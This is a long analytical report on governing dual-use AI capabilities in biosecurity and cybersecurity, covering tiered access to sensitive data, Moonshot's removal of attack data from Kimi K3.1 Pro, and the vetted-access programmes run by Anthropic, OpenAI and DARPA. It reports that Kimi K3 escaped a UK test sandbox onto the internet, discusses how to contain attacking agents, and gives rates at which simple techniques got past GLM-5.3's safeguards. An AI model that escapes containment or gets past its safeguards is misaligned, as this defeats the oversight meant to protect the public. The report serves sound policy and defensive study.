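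A patch also protects only the orders that somebody screens. Microsoft has acknowledged that DNA screening is largely voluntary and that companies apply it unevenly, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*. In 2024 the US government drew up a framework that would direct federal research money to companies that screen, but by October 2025 it was rewriting the framework. The 97% figure describes only how well four tools perform, and the share of the world's DNA orders that gets this protection is probably much lower.

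### Telling the DNA companies first

The first paper on the single toxin did not circulate widely. Horvitz brought it to a workshop in October 2023, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised against distributing it, The Tech (2025) reported. The team decided to treat the finding like a software flaw and use coordinated disclosure, telling the people who could fix the problem before telling the public.

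It still had to decide who those people were. Jacob Beal, who worked on the screening software at the research company RTX BBN, told Microsoft Research there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind" anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours. He thought such people were already close enough to the problem to be included.

The work stayed confidential for about ten months. Around July 2024 the team disclosed the weakness to the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and other organisations, and told them where to get the updated software. The team published the preprint in December, about 14 months after the workshop.

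This sequence worked partly because the industry is small and its companies already shared screening standards through the consortium, so the team could reach many of them at once. Diggans chairs the consortium's board, which must also have helped. The toxicity researchers had no similar group to approach and no patch to offer.

### Three tiers of data

Even with a patch, the team still had to decide what the final paper should contain. It consulted governments, biosecurity organisations and technical experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some thought the possible consequences were too serious for any disclosure, while others thought nobody could build defences without the data. When the team submitted a cautious manuscript to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the details it had withheld.

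The solution was to give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead and a co-author of the study, told Microsoft Research that the material is divided into three tiers. The first contains the redesigned sequences, the second adds the record of which sequences the tools flagged, and the third contains the code.

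The team sorted the material by how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, compared with assembling the public tools from scratch. This is a marginal risk assessment with a clearly stated baseline. It led the team to withhold some material but also to release more, and the *Science* paper restored much of the information missing from the preprint.

Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Alexanian said the aim was to approve most requests and define clearly what would rule somebody out. People without an institution can explain why they have none. Anyone refused gets the reasons and can dispute them.

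Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the access rules allow the information to be declassified once the risk falls, and allow another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme in perpetuity. As far as Horvitz knew, no leading scientific journal had formally accepted tiered access to dangerous information before.

### A dangerous model and dangerous test data

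The two cases needed different controls because the attack knowledge was in different places. In the toxicity case, the defensive model itself was the hazard, because what it had learned about chemical structure and toxicity could steer a search towards poisons as well as away from them. No patch could remove the harmful use while keeping the defensive one, but the company could restrict who used the model.

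In the DNA screening case, by contrast, the hazard came from testing the software, which does not itself design toxins. The tests produced thousands of redesigned sequences and a record of which ones got through. A custodian can restrict access to this material, much as Anthropic and the US nuclear agency keep the indicators behind the nuclear classifier private. The record also becomes less useful to attackers as companies install the patch, whereas a toxicity model does not lose its usefulness this way.

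The separation is incomplete, however, because the team built its variants with open-source tools that anyone can still use. Restricting access to the results mainly stops people who could not have repeated the work, and only delays a skilled attacker.

A custodian might still have helped in the toxicity case. The researchers withheld all their details, so outside chemists could not judge how many of the 40,000 candidates were realistic. That question was central to the dispute with von Csefalvay, and a few vetted specialists could have examined it without any wider release.

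### Experience since publication and objections from open science

No public figures appear to exist on how many people have asked IBBIS for the data, how many it has refused or how long it takes to decide. The available evidence suggests that others think the approach is worth copying. Wittmann and colleagues placed the data from their 2026 follow-up under the same control, and Alexanian said in October 2025 that IBBIS was discussing similar arrangements with other research teams.

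*Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, by Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, reports that members of a consortium of biosecurity organisations have taken part in several coordinated responses, including the one to the Microsoft-led study and another to a study by a different team. The consortium has drawn up data-sharing agreements and is setting up a permanent working group. One reason for a permanent group is that weaknesses in DNA screening tend to affect several tools at once, whereas a typical software flaw affects one product.

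At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued for "open science by default", with controlled access only for very specific needs. Gitter thought researchers should consider the risks much earlier and, in some cases, not do the work at all. Many developers post their models online without going through a journal, so journal rules would not reach them.

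Other participants asked who decides which users are legitimate and who pays for the system. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* makes equitable access one of its two central principles, alongside matching restrictions to risk. IBBIS uses its endowment to pay for its system, and a committee decides which users are legitimate. The committee may be fair, but this is difficult to assess without figures on its decisions.

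Access controls could also slow the response to an emergency if they cover data that people need. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), published in *Science* in February, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and keeping almost all other data open. A blog post the following month, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), asked how such restrictions would have worked early in the pandemic. Delays are less of a problem for the IBBIS collection, since a doctor facing an outbreak has little use for redesigned toxins.

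Diggans pointed out that reviewers of the DNA study disagreed widely, and that the most cautious tended to have the most influence because authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Diggans wanted agreed categories of dangerous information, so that reviewers would have to justify their objections. The toxicity paper went through similar rounds of cuts.

Restricted data also makes the main result harder to check. Someone who doubts the 97% figure has to apply for access to IBBIS, whose technical lead co-wrote the study. The company that led the study also funds the access programme. There is no sign that these ties have influenced any decision, but IBBIS could ease the concern by publishing the number of applications, approvals and refusals each year, without revealing anything about the toxins.

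## Leaving attack material out of training, or confining it: Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed-range proposal

Anthropic and IBBIS both restrict access to existing attack knowledge. A developer can also act earlier, during training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, did so in October 2026 by leaving attack material out of the training data, so that the finished model would know less about attacks. In February, a group of academics had argued for the opposite approach, in which a developer teaches a model to attack as well as possible, keeps it inside a sealed test network, and releases only defensive tools built from what it finds.

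### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026. By 5 November anyone could download the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Developers train such models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Mid-training continues this with a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3, which was released in July, with far more computing power spent on the later stages.

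That extra training made the model steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a detailed summary of the announcement, that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks. Because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, removing them could not undo whatever K3 had already learned about attacks in pretraining.

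Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to write an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choosing with the program's usual protections switched on. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

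The removal therefore erased 9.5 points of a gain of about 57. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), though a test with 42 tasks would fit too. If the test had only 21, this small loss amounts to two tasks and could easily be chance.

Moonshot's stated aim was modest. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as not wanting its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports that Moonshot considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a marginal risk argument with closed models as the baseline, which favors Moonshot because classifiers and staff who can suspend accounts limit what attackers can do with closed models. Other open-weight models are a fairer comparison. On Moonshot's figures, the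 uncut version would have overtaken V4.1-Flash, and the released version fell just behind it.

Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, because more organisations can check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The argument depends on K3.1 Pro still being good at that work, which Moonshot does not seem to have published any tests of. Maier's summary covers the exploit test in detail but mentions no test of finding flaws in order to fix them, or of writing patches.

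That omission matters because Moonshot removed "security-related" data, which could include material on fixing or avoiding flaws. A model trained on less of this material might produce less secure code for all its users. Comparing the two versions on defensive tasks would show whether the removal harmed defenders more or less than it harmed attackers.

### Filtering at the start of training

Moonshot intervened late, but Anthropic has tried removing dangerous material before training begins. It did this for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not hacking. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a classifier scored every document in the pretraining collection for harmfulness. The team removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch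 on the rest. For comparison, it trained a second model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

The classifier has to read the whole collection, so its running cost matters. Chen and colleagues tested six methods on documents that an AI model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines how much of the harmful material a classifier finds with how much of the material it flags is actually harmful. A perfect score is 1.) But Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples in the same way as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, scored 0.94.

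The team also tried using the two classifiers together, with Sonnet as a second check. The model trained on that data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, the opposite of what they intended. Chen and colleagues suspected that real documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the classifiers. A developer therefore can't judge a filter by its score alone and has to train a model on the filtered data to see the filter's effect.

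Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The team found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, prose or code at the threshold it chose.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The unfiltered model had little of the relevant knowledge to begin with, and filtering left two thirds of it in place. The team also used the same questions to choose between filters and to report the final result, which may have made the chosen filter look slightly better than it is. A multiple-choice test also cannot show whether a model could guide somebody through a real project.

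For an open-weight model, the main question is whether a user can put the missing knowledge back. Chen and colleagues left that to future work, but they cite a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues that tested it. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering also made open-weight models safer when someone deliberately retrained them on harmful text. This is an advantage over refusal training, which rarely survives such retraining, though a search tool can still supply what a filter removed.

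### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

A filter works best when the danger lies in particular documents. This is true of much of the dangerous knowledge in biology and chemistry, which consists of facts and procedures that are hard to work out by reasoning alone. In Anthropic's experiment, filtering did not remove knowledge of ordinary natural science, the closest harmless subject.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that many attacks come from reasoning about a system to find its weaknesses, without any memorised exploit. Filtering published exploits out of the training data leaves this ability intact. It also cannot prepare for attacks on obscure programs that never appeared in the data.

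Moonshot's results fit this argument. The released K3.1 Pro had no security tasks in its extra training, yet it solved more than twice as many exploit tasks as K3. Most of the gain probably came from general coding practice. This isn't a clean test, though, because the same material had not been removed from K3's pretraining. It is also hard to define what counts as "security-related", because a programmer's fix for a memory error often teaches the same lesson whether or not anyone labels the error a security problem.

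A computer can check whether an exploit works. Zhuo and colleagues point out that this clear pass-or-fail result makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning. A model could in principle relearn through practice some of what was filtered out of its training data. This practice is much harder in biology, where somebody has to make a protein in a laboratory to learn whether it works.

Filtering also hinders defenders more in cybersecurity than in chemical weapons. Few people need detailed knowledge of how to produce a nerve agent, and those who do can get it through vetted channels. But anyone who writes software for the internet needs to know how attackers break it, so even a perfect filter for hacking would withhold useful knowledge from millions of ordinary users.

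None of this proves that filtering would fail if a developer removed hacking material from the start. Testing that would be expensive, because a developer would have to pretrain two coding models, one with the material and one without, and compare how well they write exploits and patches. Filtering would be worthwhile if removing the material weakened exploit writing much more than patch writing.

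### How far behind the open models are

Whether a loss of 9.5 points matters depends on what open-weight models can already do. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. They compared it with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June, and with the leading closed US models.

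*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a full exploit. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines the assessment's scores with the average for US models from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

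| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had told it to and given it access to the network.

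The simulated network was an easy target in some respects. It had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route that worked. TechInformed notes that the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work. K3's results are less certain than the others' because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the agencies to a few tests.

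In both Moonshot's own test and the agencies' ExploitBench test, a full exploit means being able to run any code on the target. K3 achieved this on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the agencies'. Moonshot's tasks were evidently easier, at least for this model, so K3.1 Pro's 81% is weak evidence of how it would perform against Chrome.

For many attackers, the practical gap between K3 and the US models is narrower than the gap in their scores. The agencies switched off the US models' external safeguards to see what the models could do, but customers get the models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker who cannot get past a closed model's classifiers may get more help from a weaker open model.

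Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are fairly consistent. The Decoder reports that UK AISI earlier put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before.

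Staff at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from a single comparison. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. Simple techniques that failed against Claude got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and stands to benefit from the contrast, but the government agencies found K3's safeguards just as permissive.

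Moonshot's removal of attack material delayed progress by only a few weeks. K3 and K3.1 Pro came out 14 weeks apart, and over that period the score of the uncut version rose by about four points a week. At that rate, the 9.5 points lost equal a little over two weeks of progress. Points are usually harder to gain near the top of a scale, so the delay might be closer to a month.

K3's weakness in hacking may still be some evidence that missing data matters, since K3 was much closer to the leading models in general coding. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that this could explain the hacking gap, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attack requests and the copied data would have contained few answers to them. This explanation is speculative and depends on an allegation. If it is right,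 the lack of attack material held K3 back, but only until its next round of training.

### Training attackers in a closed range

Zhuo and colleagues assume that attackers will get capable AI agents whatever responsible developers do. An attack pays whenever the chance of success multiplied by the profit exceeds the cost of trying. If an attempt cost $1 and a success brought in $1,000, an attacker who failed 998 times in 1,000 would still make money. Cheap agents therefore make it worthwhile to attack small and obscure systems that attackers used to ignore. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need strong attacking agents of their own to find the flaws attackers would use and fix those first.

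The closed-range proposal has three parts. First, developers would save successive versions of an attacking agent, test each one, and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run. Second, the agent would work only in a cyber range, which is a replica of real computer systems built for practice. The range would have no connection to the public internet, limit the agent's tools, and log every action in a record that nobody could alter unnoticed. Third, developers would turn the agent's successful attacks into patches and tests, and use them to train separate agents that only detect, diagnose and repair flaws. Only these defensive agents would leave the range.

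This arrangement has a clear advantage over removal because defenders keep the benefit of a very capable attacker. The records could also show them how an attack unfolds, which a list of flaws cannot. But the paper argues for the policy without testing it, and does not specify who would audit or pay for the ranges.

A closed range may not contain the agent trained inside it. Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment and onto the internet through a configuration error, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). That model had no special training in escaping, and an agent trained to find configuration errors would be harder to contain. People could also steal the agent. Zhuo and colleagues themselves warn that models with restricted access can leak or that others can build their own versions.

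A range also cannot confine the skill itself. Under the proposal, a specialised attacker would exist only inside the range, but K3.1 Pro, a general model for coding and office work, solved most of Moonshot's exploit tasks, and anyone can download it. Confinement can at best keep the strongest attackers and their records out of circulation for a while. In February, Zhuo and colleagues described agents trained to find unknown flaws as underexplored. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was already finding such flaws.

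### Whether an agent can be defence-only

The proposal depends most on its last step, the release of agents that defend but cannot attack. The jobs Zhuo and colleagues give these agents make it hard to keep them from being able to attack. To diagnose a flaw, an agent has to work out what triggers it. To check a repair, it needs a test that fails on the old version of the program and passes on the new one, and for many flaws such a test amounts to a proof-of-concept exploit. When an agent does this well on software that nobody has patched, it produces the list of flaws an attacker would want.

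There is still a real gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it. In the government tests, K3 made progress on many of the Chrome vulnerabilities but didn't turn any into a full exploit. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, similarly found that the model was useful in vulnerability research but did not reach a confirmed security impact. The study by Saebo and colleagues also supports this distinction, since the weakest proofs of concept gave an exploit-writing model no comparable help. An agent could help a maintainer by finding flaws without developing exploits for them.

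However, the gap may close as models improve. GLM-5.2 built no full exploits in the government tests, but its successor could build them without help a few months later. A defensive agent based on a strong general model would already have much of the missing skill, whatever its later training focused on.

Much then depends on how developers release the agent. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict its tools, withhold its proofs of concept and check that customers own the software they submit. "Defence-only" would describe the service as a whole, and its safety would depend on the same kinds of controls that Zhuo and colleagues criticise in existing models. If developers publish the weights, those controls no longer apply. Users could retrain the agent, and the paper does not explain why it would resist retraining better than other models do.

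Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They say it may be difficult to keep attack skills in responsible hands through a model's training alone, and they suggest giving only authorised users access to the deeper abilities. That is sensible, but it moves the proposal towards vetted access and away from agents that anybody can use. Teams in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, have released open-source systems that find and patch flaws, without claiming that such systems are useless to attackers.

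Researchers could test the defence-only claim much as Moonshot tested its removal of attack material. They would give the defensive agent and the general model it was built from the same exploit tasks, before and after briefly retraining both on attack material. If the defensive agent scored no higher than the general model either time, its training in the range would have added little that attackers could use. A higher score would mean that it had learned some of the attacking agent's skill through the patches and tests, and that it needed the same restrictions as the attacking agent when released.

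## Vetted access and open release: Project Glasswing, Trusted Access for Cyber and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

If a defensive agent can also attack, its developer has to decide who may use it, and three programmes differ widely in who gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations it had chosen. OpenAI had started a programme in February for people who verify their identity, and by April was expanding it to thousands of them. DARPA required the finalists in a competition that ended in August 2025 to publish their bug-finding and patching systems for anyone to use.

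### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase and security companies such as CrowdStrike. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission).

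Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. This made the hacking ability hard to withhold separately from the model's other abilities. Anthropic wanted to sell models of this class widely, but said it first needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic gave three examples of flaws the model had found. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third was a set of flaws in Linux that together let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these before the company described them.

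For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document about the flaw. Attackers learn nothing about the flaw from the hash. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the finding when it published the hash.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them by how much harm an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

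Anthropic declined to name the new participants, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access. The secrecy may be justified, since a public list would identify targets for anyone who wants to steal access. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic applied its criterion consistently.

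### Anthropic's three tiers

A hand-picked list cannot grow very far, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. In August, it took the further step of giving more people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. A customer of the company's scanning product submits code and gets back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer never writes a prompt for Mythos, so cannot ask it for an exploit.

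This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The product is for code the customer owns, and a customer who broke that condition would get a list of unpatched flaws in somebody else's code.

In October Anthropic opened direct access to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, and it moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

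| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | The riskiest tests, on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

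An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can show that it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can provide a recent report or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

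Most of this evidence concerns identity and competence. Purpose is much harder to check, and Anthropic has to rely on the applicant's description of the work and, for Red Team Access, on an in-house team's confirmation that someone with authority over the system approves each test. An established security team is less likely to be a front for criminals, but its credentials are weak evidence of what an individual employee will do.

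Anthropic therefore also watches what approved users do. It requires participants to let it keep their data, for 30 days by default with Mythos models, though some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this. People review what its automated monitors flag. Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other things. Approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

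The access tiers differ more in their safeguards than in the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the current Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can pay to use Fable, but classifiers block or limit its work in risky areas. Vetted users get Mythos with fewer blocks.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began with identity checks for individuals instead of a list of partners. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies the checks on the grounds that the maintainer of some code and someone planning to break in could make the same request to find vulnerabilities, and that blocking all such requests would obstruct honest work.

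By April, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber offered three ways to get access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Individuals could verify themselves on a web page, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed the fewest restrictions could apply for an invitation-only tier. The highest tier got a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI aimed to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

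Vetting did not always help defenders much. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded that month by reorganising access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and authorised attacks. It also released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red users.

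OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains why the company trained a separate model. Refusals come from two layers. Filters outside the model screen requests, and Blue access removes those. But the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has also learned to refuse the requests that look most like attacks, and lifting the outer filters does not change that. OpenAI tested this with requests for advanced work such as chaining exploits and getting past logins:

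| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The previous specialised model, which was already restricted to vetted users, failed to complete more than four in ten of these requests. Blue is not meant for requests of this kind, so the test does not measure how much it helps with everyday defence.

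GPT-5.6-Cyber refused fewer requests than the general model but did not always perform better. It was better at turning known flaws into exploits on one test, but the general model did best at the standard length on ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome flaws. The general model was also better at finding and reporting flaws in a program, apparently because the specialised model wrote less detailed reports. Much of the benefit to Red users therefore came from fewer refusals.

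OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. It also reported three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. At the time of the announcement, it was still working with maintainers to fix these.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research tools. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity.

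OpenAI rated the hacking ability of its new cybersecurity model Critical on the company's own risk scale, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI first gave the model to a small number of approved customers because of concern that malicious users could greatly strengthen their attacks with it.

In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals. Its help pages now limit applications for Red, the higher tier, to businesses, though a few individuals may have access as exceptions. OpenAI also requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and customers must restrict access to permitted network addresses. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so individual defenders can use the newest general models only on the same terms as everyone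 else.

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. Users may use it only for internal work on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI monitors use and does not automatically exempt Daybreak customers from data retention. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, intended use, risk and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

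### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's competition required builders to pass an entry test but set none for people who later used their systems. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest's records and the finalists' code, each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit with commercial language models. Its system then ran for about 143 hours with no human help.

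The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not have memorised the answers. A system earned up to two points for an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing, and up to six for a patch. These points fell by up to half as a team took longer, and frequent wrong answers lowered its score. The organisers also tested every patch against the inputs that other teams had found, which exposed patches that stopped one way of triggering a flaw but not others.

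An earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, had machines write exploits against each other. The AI Cyber Challenge rewarded repair most and required only the weakest kind of proof of a vulnerability, an input that crashes the program. These rules suit a system intended for public release, because a crashing input is usually enough for a maintainer and gives an attacker little help.

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The patched flaws were 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each competition task cost about $152. A maintainer who installs only one of the systems should expect less, because these totals combine the results of all seven.

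The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The teams wrote 11 patches for these, all for Java according to CyberScoop. On planted flaws, the systems had done about equally well in both languages. Six C flaws is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that results on planted flaws may overstate how well the systems handle real ones.

Maintainers still needed to know about the findings, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) brought in a non-profit and a security company to check them and help the projects resolve them. A daily.dev summary of OpenSSF's account gives a total of 27 confirmed flaws.

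From early on, teams had to release their tools under an open-source licence to accept prize money or enter the final, according to a message archived by Openwall (2024). Four of the seven systems were online on the day of the results. Anyone can download them without proving their identity or stating a purpose, and the teams cannot see how people use them.

After the contest, the team behind FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, ran the system on other open-source projects and found 62 flaws in 26 of them. Maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36. In April 2026, OpenSSF took over OSS-CRS, a framework that also came out of the contest (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

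This experience is weaker evidence for opening up a model like Mythos than it may seem. The teams published software that directs language models, but not the models themselves, which are the most capable part of these systems. Anyone who runs one of the systems with a closed model still has to pass the model developer's classifiers and account checks. However, five of the seven systems used a software library that can send requests to different model providers, so switching to an open-weight model is probably not difficult.

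### Flaws found and flaws fixed

OpenAI has also paid for help with open-source software. In June the security company Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest, began a project called Patch the Planet that pairs its engineers and OpenAI's models with maintainers. The company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. The table lists this alongside the other programmes' results.

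| Programme | Flaws found | Fixes reported |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing partners, to June 2026 | More than 10,000 of high or critical severity | No count in the June announcement |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 of high severity | Mozilla began releasing fixes, no count |
| Patch the Planet, first week | Hundreds | 64 proposed code changes |
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 43 |
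| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 18 | 11 patches written |
| FuzzingBrain after the contest | 62 | 36 |

Glasswing found by far the most vulnerabilities, but this is weak evidence that restricted access works better than open release, because its partners also had a stronger model and far more money. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits, roughly a hundred times the combined budget of the seven AI Cyber Challenge finalists in the final round.

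The open projects have given fuller accounts of what happened to the flaws they found. Anyone can look up whether a public project has accepted a patch, while Glasswing's partners mostly work on their own code and decide what to disclose. The number of flaws fixed matters more than the number found, because a flaw that has been found but not fixed is a danger if the record of it leaks. Anthropic calls checking, reporting and patching the new bottleneck.

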